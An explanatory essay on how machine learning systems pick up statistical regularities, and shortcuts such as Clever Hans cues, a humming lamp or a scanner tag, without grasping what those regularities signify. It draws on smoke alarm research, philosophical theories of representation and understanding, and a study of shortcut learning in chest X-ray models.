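# Understanding and the Detection of Statistical Regularities in Machine Learning Systems

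## Patterns, signals and what they mean

A machine learning system is a computer program whose makers fit it to examples instead of writing out rules for it to follow. Many such systems can find a pattern in data, and predict well from it, without any grasp of what the pattern is a sign of. Similarly, a household smoke alarm detects particles in the air but cannot distinguish a burning sofa from burnt toast. Philosophers ask what that grasp would consist in, and engineers worry about how far anyone should trust a warning from a system that lacks it.

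A smoke alarm illustrates the difference between three things that people often conflate in ordinary talk: a regularity, what it signifies, and what someone should do about it. The regularity is a statistical pattern in which a certain density of particles in household air tends to go with fire. What it signifies is what it is a sign of beyond the data, which on a particular evening could be a fire or burnt toast. The right response might be to leave the building, open a window or call the fire brigade. The alarm deals only with the regularity, so the people in the house have to work out the other two, usually by checking the kitchen.

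How often toast sets off a smoke alarm depends on its sensor. An ionization alarm uses a speck of radioactive material to keep a small current flowing through the air, and it sounds when particles weaken the current. A photoelectric alarm sounds when particles scatter light onto a sensor. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024), in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, compared older alarms of both types with newer models in a mock kitchen at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They ran 120 tests of normal cooking, none of which ended in a fire. When they toasted white bread to a dark brown with the extractor hood off, the older ionization alarms sounded in every test, the newer models in half and the older photoelectric alarms in none.

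The photoelectric alarms did better with toast only because they respond weakly to what it gives off, not because they could tell it from fire. With the hood off, the same alarms sounded in three quarters of the tests with frying bacon. (All the alarms hung less than two metres from the cooker, so the fractions are probably higher than in a typical home.) As Mensch put it in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, "cooking is almost a fire". Cooking and fires have overlapping effects on the air, so an alarm that measures only the air can sound for either.

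Deciding how to respond to an alarm is a separate step from detecting smoke, and London's fire service responds differently for different buildings. According to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*, crews do not attend an automatic alarm between 7am and 8.30pm unless someone calls to confirm a fire, except in houses and flats, where they go without confirmation. The change for commercial buildings dates from 29 October 2024, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire alarm systems explained*. An office and a flat might have the same sensor and the same smoke and still get different responses, presumably because the stakes differ. An engineer could also wire the alarm to cut the power to the stove automatically, but detecting smoke particles does not determine whether a warning system should act in this way or only advise.

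### Clever Hans

The best-known case of success that rested on the wrong regularity is that of a horse named Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard, where the horse answered questions by tapping his forefoot. Hans appeared to add fractions, give calendar dates and spell words using a numbered table of letters. Von Osten charged no admission, and strangers got correct answers when he was away. In September a committee of thirteen, including a circus manager who knew how animals are usually signalled, watched the horse and found no trick. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then organised a closer inquiry. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments, most of which Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran himself.

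Pfungst's central idea was to ask questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans numerals on cards that no person could see, and alternated these trials with others in which the questioner had looked at the card. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the experimenters repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. Alternating the trials helped rule out fatigue and stubbornness, which would have made Hans fail both kinds.

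Hans therefore needed help from the questioner. He answered just as well when the questioner had not asked the question, even silently, so the help had to come while he was tapping. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to test whether the help was visual. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. In more than a third of the earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether the horse had looked round the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded, as several observers did, that Hans needed no visual sign.

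The cue was posture. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst later took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same sort of movement, usually smaller than a millimetre.

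Finally he gave the cue at the wrong number. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. This is stronger evidence than the failures with blinders, which show that Hans needed to see the questioner. Here the questioner's movement determined the answer even when it was arithmetically wrong.

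Von Osten believed he was rewarding arithmetic when he gave Hans bread or carrots for the right number of taps. According to Pfungst, the wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson and meant nothing to the horse, but von Osten always made a small movement at the end of the tapping. So Hans learned to associate the reward with that movement. This explanation is a reconstruction, because the four years of lessons had ended before the investigation began, but it fits all the test results.

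In almost every check the horse passed, the questioner knew the answer, so the checks could not show whether he was calculating or watching people. They had looked demanding because he faced new problems and about forty people got at least some answers from him. More problems of the same kind, even thousands, would not have settled the question.

### Training, scores and thresholds

Training a model is much like von Osten's lessons. The developer collects examples and pairs each with the right answer, called its label. For a learned fire detector, these might be thousands of sensor recordings, each labelled "fire" or "no fire". The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program feeds in a recording, compares the model's output with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors are small.

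Training uses the label only as a target, so the model can learn to match it using anything in the recordings that helps. Suppose the developers of a fire detector staged all their fires in one laboratory, where a lamp hummed. The hum would then predict the label as well as the smoke does, and possibly better, because it is the same every time.

A trained detector usually outputs a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for inputs that resemble the examples labelled "fire". A score of 0.9 can be read as a nine-in-ten chance of fire only if someone has checked that about nine in ten cases with that score were fires. The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, a recording that scores 0.85 sets off the alarm and one that scores 0.75 does not. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.7, both recordings set it off, and the detector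 will catch more fires but also raise more false alarms, such as those caused by toast.

The panel that revised the US smoke alarm standard faced the same trade-off between detecting fires and avoiding false alarms. It required alarms to respond well to both smouldering and flaming fires. Because it worried that this would make them too sensitive, it also added a test in which the alarm must stay silent while two hamburgers broil. NIST found that alarms built to the new standard produced about as many nuisance alarms during cooking as the old ones. Its researchers count this as a success because the new alarms are meant to respond to more kinds of fire.

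Developers test a model on examples they held back from training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it does not show why a model succeeds. For example, if a lamp hummed during every staged fire used to develop a fire detector, the hum is in the held-out recordings too, and a model that relies on it will still score well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that test data for image classifiers often contain the same coincidental associations as the training data, so scores stay high during evaluation and can fall sharply once the model moves to a new environment. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, and they call a regularity that works in the training data but fails elsewhere a shortcut.

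Moving a system to a new environment is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the system's training data and the data it receives in use. This happens when a detector fitted to recordings from one laboratory is installed in people's homes. Smoke alarms have had a similar problem, although they don't learn from data. The first alarm tests used sofa cushions filled with cotton or horsehair, but many modern cushions contain polyurethane foam, which burns faster. When NIST tested 45 older alarms in 2016, none could pass the new standard.

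### False alarms, missed events and base rates

A detector, such as a smoke detector, can raise a false alarm, as when toast sets it off, or miss a real event, as when a mattress smoulders and no alarm sounds. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. How likely an alarm is to signal a real event depends on the threshold and also on the base rate, which is how common the event is among all the cases monitored. If fires break out on 10 of 10,000 monitored evenings, the base rate is 0.1%.

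Suppose that a detector catches 9 of those 10 fires and sounds on 1% of the 9,990 evenings without a fire. That makes 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of events that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that set it off, then

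positive predictive value = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

In a workshop where something catches fire on one day in ten, the same detector gives 900 true alarms and 90 false ones over 10,000 days, so its positive predictive value is 91%. This is higher than in the first example only because fires are more common. People use "false alarm rate" for both the share of harmless evenings that produce an alarm and the share of alarms that are false. In the first example, the former was 1% and the latter about 92%.

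Real figures can be lower still. London Fire Brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarm calls in 2025, and it says that under 1% of calls from non-residential buildings turn out to be fires. This positive predictive value covers only the alarms that reach the brigade. The alarms can still be useful, since one real fire in a hundred calls may justify attending the other ninety-nine, depending on how much harm a late response would do and what else the crews could have been doing.

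But false alarms do more than waste journeys. They also change what people do. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported, in its account of a study begun in 2008, that occupants had disabled as many as 20% of the smoke alarms in American homes, and it named frequent alarms from cooking as a reason. The figure is old, but Mensch makes the same observation about people who put up with repeated nuisance alarms. A disabled alarm misses every fire, so enough false alarms can lead to missed events.

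### Unusual conditions

A monitor is a detector that checks a running process for danger. Nearly all the data available to train or test it comes from normal operation. If the base rate of danger is 0.1%, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. High overall accuracy can therefore be almost no evidence that a monitor detects the few dangerous cases it is meant to catch.

Dangerous events are rare, and the conditions that cause them, such as a failed part, a new material or an operator trying something for the first time, often change the rest of the data too. The regularities the monitor relies on have therefore had the least testing in the conditions where people most need it.

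Whether a learned regularity still holds when conditions change depends on why it held to begin with. Particles go with fire because burning produces them, and that remains true of a new kind of sofa, though the amount and timing may change. The lamp's hum went with fire only because of where the developers made their recordings. Both regularities can yield the same score and do equally well on held-out examples, so their past success gives no basis for choosing between them. Someone who also knows what each one means has reason to expect the first to survive a move to another building and the second to fail.

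## Philosophical accounts of grasping what a regularity signifies

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the word "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles, and three rings of a bus bell mean that the bus is full. If the conductor rings three times by mistake, the rings still mean that the bus is full, but if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles. Grice called the kind of meaning spots have natural meaning. Smoke has it too, and so does any regularity that signifies something without anyone having intended it to.

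The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of information on a similar idea in the 1980s. On his account, a state of an instrument indicates a fact if, under the instrument's operating conditions, the state would not occur unless the fact held. High probability is not enough. So in a kitchen where toast can set off the smoke alarm, the sound of the alarm does not indicate fire, but at most particles in the air.

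If a smoke alarm indicates only particles, it is correct when toast sets it off. This is odd, because we normally call that a false alarm. Natural meaning cannot be false, so it cannot by itself explain what makes an alarm false.

Every internal state of a detector correlates with many things at once, which makes it hard to say which of them the state represents. In an ionization smoke alarm, a drop in current correlates with particles in the chamber, smoke in the hall, fire, and burnt toast. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why one should say that such a state represents fire and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it represents fire-or-toast and is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as one that any theory of representation has to solve, including one for machine learning.

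A researcher can look inside a system and still not know what its internal states represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is the external condition it represents. A researcher may find a vehicle in a neural network, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture shows a cat. That correlation does not settle whether the pattern represents cats or cat-shaped things, because it is consistent with both.

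### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that a state's content depends on its function, and that its history determines that function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains function using the example of the heart, which has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts for doing so. A state in a frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out at small dark things. On Millikan's account, the state represents food, because it helped frogs survive by making them catch food. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the state has occurred without the food it needs to perform its function, and this is a mistake. Because states can fail to perform their functions, Millikan's account allows for error in a way that correlation alone does not.

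*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of selection that does for a network what natural selection does for the frog. On this view, the function of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers) depends on how they helped to reduce the error during training. Dretske also gave learning this role, holding that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing.

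In the laboratory where the fire detector was trained, a lamp hummed during every staged fire. Training preserved an internal state that responds to the hum, because that state helped the detector match the label "fire". On Millikan's theory, the state represents the condition that made it useful, which was presumably fire. If so, it misrepresents when the lamp hums and there is no fire. On Karen Neander's theory, which also rests on selection, the state represents the feature of the environment that it has the function of responding to. That seems to be the hum, in which case the state is correct even when there is no fire. Fodor thought this indeterminacy counted against the whole approach, since selection cannot separate two conditions that always occurred together.

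Even if Millikan is right, a state can have content, and can even be mistaken, in an animal or machine that does not grasp what the content is about. Clever Hans stopped tapping in response to a head movement, and he got bread for doing so because the movement came when the count was correct. By Millikan's test, the state in Hans that responded to the movement might well represent that the count was correct, even though Hans knew no arithmetic.

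Philosophers disagree about what the training of language models selects for. In pre-training, the main stage, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in existing text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this favours continuations because they are probable, not because they are true, though they are often both. Fine-tuning, a later stage, tends to penalise answers for being false or incoherent. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises the same doubt about pre-training and reports a suggestion by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that further training can tie a model's states to the world. This seems right, but where people supply the feedback, they reward what seems true to them, so on questions they cannot check, the training selects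 for answers that seem true.

Theories based on history also have a well-known odd consequence. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact physical copy of a living person, this "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but on a strict reading its thoughts would be about nothing, because it would have no history of selection. A random number generator that happened to produce the weights of a trained fire detector would raise the same puzzle, since the accidental detector would catch exactly the same fires. *The Concept of Representation in ML* favours the philosopher Nicholas Shea's more relaxed theory, in which content also depends on what the rest of the system does with a state. Someone who has to rely on the detector should care mostly about what its states do now. History still matters as evidence, because knowing about the lamp is the easiest way to predict when the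 detector will fail.

### Grasping how things hang together

Philosophers who write about understanding, as opposed to representation, mostly hold that it requires grasping connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find broad agreement on this. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm as an ability to see how the parts of something fit together. For example, a person could memorise which of fifty sofas burn quickly without seeing what those sofas have in common. Knowing that polyurethane foam burns faster than cotton would help them predict how another sofa will burn.

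Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, holds that scientists understand a theory when they have the skill to work out roughly what it implies for a situation without doing the exact calculation. A fire engineer with this skill can tell without a simulation that shutting a door will slow a fire. De Regt's account concerns what people can do in their heads, so it does not transfer easily to machines. The demand for connections may transfer better, if someone can say what counts as a connection inside a network.

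One proposal starts from an idea of Daniel Dennett's. In 1991 he suggested that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, and if people can use it to predict better than chance. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, states the first part in terms of description length. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits needed to list the data, *L*(*H*) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The hypothesis compresses the data if

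*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

Suppose the fire laboratory made 1,000 recordings, half of them with a fire. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits, one for each recording. A rule about how smoke builds up might take 200 bits to state and get ten recordings wrong. Identifying one recording among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the ten corrections add 100 bits, for a total of 300. The rule "fire whenever the lamp hums" might take only 50 bits and need no corrections, so it would compress the labels even more than the smoke rule does.

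Freeborn points out that compression cannot be the whole of understanding. He adds that the regularity must persist in new data from the same source, without the accidental features of the original sample. A shortcut also compresses, but it captures a regularity specific to the sample. Most trained networks are somewhere between a lookup table, which stores every case and compresses nothing, and a compact rule that holds everywhere.

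### The case against machine understanding

John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is the most famous argument that a machine cannot understand language just by manipulating symbols. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule-book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers read like a native speaker's. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Searle assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so no test score can refute his argument.

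Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised rules would form a second system in the man's head, whose understanding he does not share. It is hard to see what observation could settle the disagreement.

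Freeborn allows the whole room to count as the agent, and on his criteria, whether it understands depends on what is in the book. If the book pairs each possible question with an answer, it is a giant lookup table and the room understands nothing. A much shorter book would have to rely on regularities in Chinese, and perhaps in the world it describes, so the room might understand. Searle would reject this because he thinks the man's ignorance settles the matter whatever the book contains. Freeborn's reply does at least replace a question about intuitions with one that people can investigate.

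The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because text contains only the forms of language. They define meaning as a relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

Bender and Koller illustrate the point with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable, and the octopus taps the cable and learns the statistics of the traffic. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages the small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it has nothing useful to send.

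Bender and Koller's bear example has not held up well as a forecast about language models. Current chatbots can give sensible advice in such a case, if only because people have written so much about bears and sticks. That alone does not refute the argument, since a system could repeat the advice without knowing what a bear is. A better reply is that text carries traces of the world it describes, and a system may have to reconstruct some of that world to predict the text. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to training on form alone, so it does not cover models that also learn from images, or, arguably, models fine-tuned on judgements of truth.

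Only the argument's definition of meaning remains. If meaning requires a connection to what a speaker intends, a model may lack it even if it tracks bears and sticks well.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl complained in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, amount to curve fitting. His complaint rests on a distinction between seeing and doing. P(fire | hum) is the probability of a fire given that someone hears the hum, and in the laboratory it is close to 1. P(fire | do(hum)) is the probability of a fire given that someone switches on the lamp to make it hum, and it is no higher than usual because such lamps do not start fires. A system that has learned only the first probability has no basis for estimating the second.

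Running a theatrical smoke machine does not start a fire either. Smoke and the hum differ when someone intervenes by lighting a fire. P(smoke | do(fire)) is high almost everywhere, while P(hum | do(fire)) is the usual rate of humming lamps. Developers cannot learn this from the laboratory recordings without an assumption about what causes what, or an experiment that separates the two.

Freeborn accepts that neural networks are curve fitters. A common type computes a surface made of flat pieces that meet at edges, and training bends this surface until it fits the data. He argues that this leaves open what the finished surface has captured, because a fitted curve can preserve the structure of the thing it describes. One could also reply that a system that acts and observes the results does collect evidence about interventions. Neither reply helps a network that has only received the laboratory's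 recordings. Freeborn mentions causal understanding, which would have to hold up under interventions, as a possible extension of his account but doesn't develop it. Pearl's objection still holds for the stronger kind of understanding he has in mind.

### Freeborn's definition

Freeborn does not try to say what people ordinarily mean by "understanding". He proposes a deliberately thin notion that could apply to a person, an organisation or a machine. An agent understands a property of some target system to the extent that it meets four conditions:

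- The agent contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

A model is adequate if it is good enough for the predictions it is used to make, so it may simplify or even distort. The bridge principles are the stable links between the model and the world. In a fire detector, they include the sensor that converts measurements of the air into numbers and the threshold that determines when a score triggers an alarm. Freeborn counts them as part of the agent only if the designers fixed them before use and the system applies them automatically. Otherwise, an outside observer could interpret the internal states afterwards and credit the machine with the observer's own understanding.

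To detect memorising, he proposes changing things that should make no difference. Write *p̂*(*ω*) for the system's prediction about a situation *ω*, and *π* for a change that leaves intact whatever determines the property. The system should then satisfy

*p̂*(*ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*π*(*ω*))

for all such changes within the intended range of use. The wider the range of changes that the predictions survive, the more the system understands. The difficulty is in choosing the changes. Someone has to know already that the lamp is irrelevant to fire before it occurs to them to switch it off, and Freeborn concedes that the choice depends on what the investigators are interested in.

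One of Freeborn's examples uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which included twelve oppositions, when the planet stood opposite the Sun in the sky, and ten further measurements. He fitted two systems to them. The baseline mapped a date directly to a position in the sky. It reproduced the observations and captured real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards. The other system could adjust only the parameters of an elliptical orbit, and fixed geometry converted that orbit into a position in the sky. It arrived at an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days.

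Freeborn credits the baseline with a little understanding and the orbital system with more, because the orbital system derives many observations from one simple structure. But he built the ellipse into that system, so it only had to find the right numbers for a kind of curve that Kepler had to discover. Freeborn calls it debatable how far this is a case of understanding in deep learning. The example better supports his separate claim that the choice of bridge principles and representation limits what a system can come to understand.

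In another example, Freeborn trained a network on the values of a function at single points in space. The points where the learned function equals zero form a ring-shaped surface with exactly one hole, although no training example contained information about holes. Freeborn concludes that the system has some understanding of this property. But the network does not report the number of holes; a separate procedure extracts the surface and counts them. His main text treats this procedure as part of the agent, while a footnote describes the extraction step as a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the agent never derives the property and so fails a condition of Freeborn's own definition.

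His broader claim, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, is that deep learning systems often have real understanding in his sense, but that it usually falls short of the scientific ideal of a few explicit principles from which a wide range of facts follows. He describes several ways this happens. A network may work with internal variables that match nothing natural in its subject, or mix several factors together so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. It may assemble its competence from local pieces, so that a small, harmless change in the input moves it from a piece that works to one that doesn't. It may also rely on a regularity that exists only in the training data. He thinks such patchworks are common because training finds them easily and puts little pressure on the network to reorganise once the errors are small.

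The hypothesis would explain why the same system can do one hard task very well and fail at an easier one. The evidence for it is still limited, since Freeborn's four worked examples are small systems chosen because they are easy to inspect, and he leaves general language models for later work. He also grants that much human skill, such as catching a ball, is probably just as piecemeal. If so, fracture is a matter of degree and doesn't distinguish machines from people.

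### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz focus on language models. They adopt the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections, and ask what inside a model could make those connections. Their answer has three tiers, each building on the one below.

Conceptual understanding is the lowest tier. A model has it when a single internal state, called a feature, connects many appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

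Beckmann and Queloz return to Fodor's problem when they explain why this is more than a correlation. The feature has to respond to the bridge under many descriptions, and it should reach its highest levels only for that bridge, or it might be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also has to affect what the model writes. When researchers forced it far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. To account for the possibility of error, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the argument that training gives internal states a function.

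State-of-the-world understanding adds connections that hold because of how the world happens to be. A model that links Marie Curie to being a physicist has learned a fact, because nothing in the concept of Marie Curie makes her one. Many such links stay fixed after training. The understanding is dynamic if the model also updates its internal record as the situation changes, as the Othello network did with each move.

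A model with principled understanding no longer needs to store separate facts, because it has found a procedure that produces them all. One example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the training examples, and after much more training it computed the answers by a general method. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. One might object that a pocket calculator also adds by a general method, and few people would say that it understands addition. The obvious difference is that the network discovered its method during training, while the calculator's designers supplied theirs. This reply makes understanding depend partly on history, which also matters in Millikan's account, and so it raises the same question of whether an accidental copy without that history would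 understand.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text and crude shortcuts up to general procedures, with little central control. They don't claim that models usually work at the highest tier. A bad mechanism can override a good one. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that handled the logical form of an argument correctly, yet the model accepted valid arguments less often when their premises were implausible. So even broad success does not show which kind of mechanism produced an answer. People usually infer understanding from one another's success, but Beckmann and Queloz think this inference is much weaker for language models.

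### One detector under both accounts

Suppose two networks detect fires equally well on held-out recordings from the laboratory with the lamp. One relies on the hum, and the other on how smoke builds up.

Freeborn's test separates the hum network from the smoke network when someone switches off the lamp and lights a fire. The hum network stays silent, so it fails, even though it compressed the training data very well. The smoke network sounds the alarm, and if it also works in other buildings, it understands something about fire. It may still fail with foam sofas after doing well with cotton ones, in which case its understanding is fractured. More training cannot make it reliably tell frying bacon from a fire, because, like a smoke alarm, it measures only the air. It would need different bridge principles, such as a heat sensor or a camera.

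Beckmann and Queloz would ask how the smoke network detects fires. It may have a single internal state that responds to smouldering mattresses, burning oil and electrical fires, stays low for steam and toast, and triggers the alarm. That would be a simple analogue of a concept of fire. Or the network may have a separate heuristic for each type of fire that the laboratory staged. Its alarms could be just as accurate on those types, and Freeborn could still credit it with a fractured understanding, but Beckmann and Queloz would presumably find no unifying concept. To reach their higher tiers, the network would have to track where the fire is and how it is spreading, or contain something like a rule that connects fuel, air and smoke. Training a detector with one sensor and a yes-or-no label is unlikely to produce either.

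Pearl's disagreement with the defenders of machine understanding is partly about facts. Everyone would agree about the hum network once the lamp is off. But Pearl and the defenders may expect different things of the smoke network in conditions that nobody has recorded, and creating those conditions can show who is right. Sceptics who hold that language models use only surface statistics of words are also making a factual claim, about what is inside the models, and experiments can count against it.

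Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to either network, because both learned from measurements of real fires rather than text. It would apply to a language model trained only on fire reports. Whether such a model could predict the course of a fire unlike any in the reports is a factual question. If it could, Bender and Koller might accept this but still deny that the model had learned what "fire" means, because they tie meaning to what speakers intend. They and their critics would then agree about what the model can do and disagree only about the word "meaning".

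Searle could accept all of these results in advance, since he assumes that the man in his room passes every test. He would still say that the smoke network lacks something real, though having it would make no difference to when the alarm sounds, and he would not regard the disagreement as merely verbal. Freeborn uses "understanding" in a technical sense that does not require whatever Searle thinks is missing, so both could be right about the network.

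## How training finds regularities regardless of what they signify

A fire detector that relies on a humming lamp can be an excellent solution to the problem its developers set. They set that problem as a formula. Suppose there are *n* training examples, where *x*ᵢ is the input of example *i* (a recording, say) and *y*ᵢ is its label. The model turns the input into an output *f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), where *θ* stands for all its adjustable numbers. Training looks for the *θ* with the smallest average loss:

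minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) · Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ)

The loss *ℓ* is a penalty for each output, and the sum runs over all the examples. For yes-or-no labels, developers commonly use −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

The formula doesn't include the reason an input goes with its label. A doctor may know that a shadow on a chest X-ray comes from fluid in the lung and that a letter in the corner comes from the scanner, but both enter the formula as pixels.

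The same is true of the way training adjusts a model. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and converts the total into a probability. After each example, training changes the weight of feature *j* by a small multiple of

(*y* − *q*) · *x*ⱼ

where *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, *q* is the model's predicted probability of disease, and *x*ⱼ is the value of the feature. The weight grows if the feature tends to be present in patients whose risk the model underestimated. If the letter and the shadow swapped places throughout the data, their weights would swap too. Deep networks build their own features in many layers, which makes the adjustments harder to follow, but they minimise the same kind of average.

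### The scanner tag

In an invented example, half the X-rays at a hospital show a disease. A certain shadow is a true sign of the disease, and at this hospital and everywhere else it appears in 80% of sick patients' X-rays and 20% of healthy patients'. One of the hospital's scanners prints a small tag on its images. Because staff use that scanner mainly on the wards with the sickest patients, the tag appears on 95% of sick patients' X-rays and 5% of healthy patients'. The tag and the shadow occur independently of each other among patients with the disease, and also among those without it.

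Write *t* = 1 if the tag is present and −1 if it is absent, and *s* likewise for the shadow. The weights that minimise the average loss are the logarithms of the two ratios: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the tag and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 for the shadow. The model then computes

log-odds of disease = 2.94*t* + 1.39*s*

and predicts disease when the total is above zero. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the tag decides every case. The model is right for 95% of patients.

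The model still uses the shadow to some extent, which changes its confidence. The tag and the shadow conflict in 230 of every 1,000 patients, and the tag is right in 190 of those, so following the tag when they conflict makes the model more accurate at this hospital. The average loss is 0.50 for a model that uses only the shadow, 0.20 with only the tag, and 0.16 with both.

Now the hospital sells the model to another one, where the tag is on half of all images whether or not the patient is sick. Accuracy falls to 50%, although a model that used only the shadow would still get 80%. The model's confidence does not change, because it computes the same log-odds as before:

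| Tag and shadow | Model's confidence | Right at the first hospital | Right at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Conflict | 83% | 83% | 20% |

When the tag and the shadow conflict, a doctor at the second hospital would do much better by reversing the model's answer. Held-out images from the first hospital would not have revealed this, and more training images from there would only have made the estimate of 2.94 more precise.

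The tag in this example is the stronger of the two cues, but real networks may also favour a cue because it is easy to learn. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning as a general failure of training by average error. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) summarises it as models learning the easiest rule that predicts the labels. A printed mark in a fixed position is presumably easier to learn than a faint shadow whose shape differs from patient to patient.

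### Chest X-rays

Data from real hospitals contained a regularity similar to the scanner tag. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai.

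Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network could easily rank patients this way, because a separate network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

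The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It reached 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, while networks trained on only one hospital had reached 0.802 and 0.750 on the same groups. Pooling the data had hardly changed how well the network detected pneumonia within each hospital, so most of the apparent gain must have come from giving Mount Sinai patients higher pneumonia scores than NIH patients.

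Zech and colleagues then drew samples in which the hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold in either direction, its score improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. Still, this experiment is better evidence about the cause than the original comparison, in which the hospitals differed in many ways.

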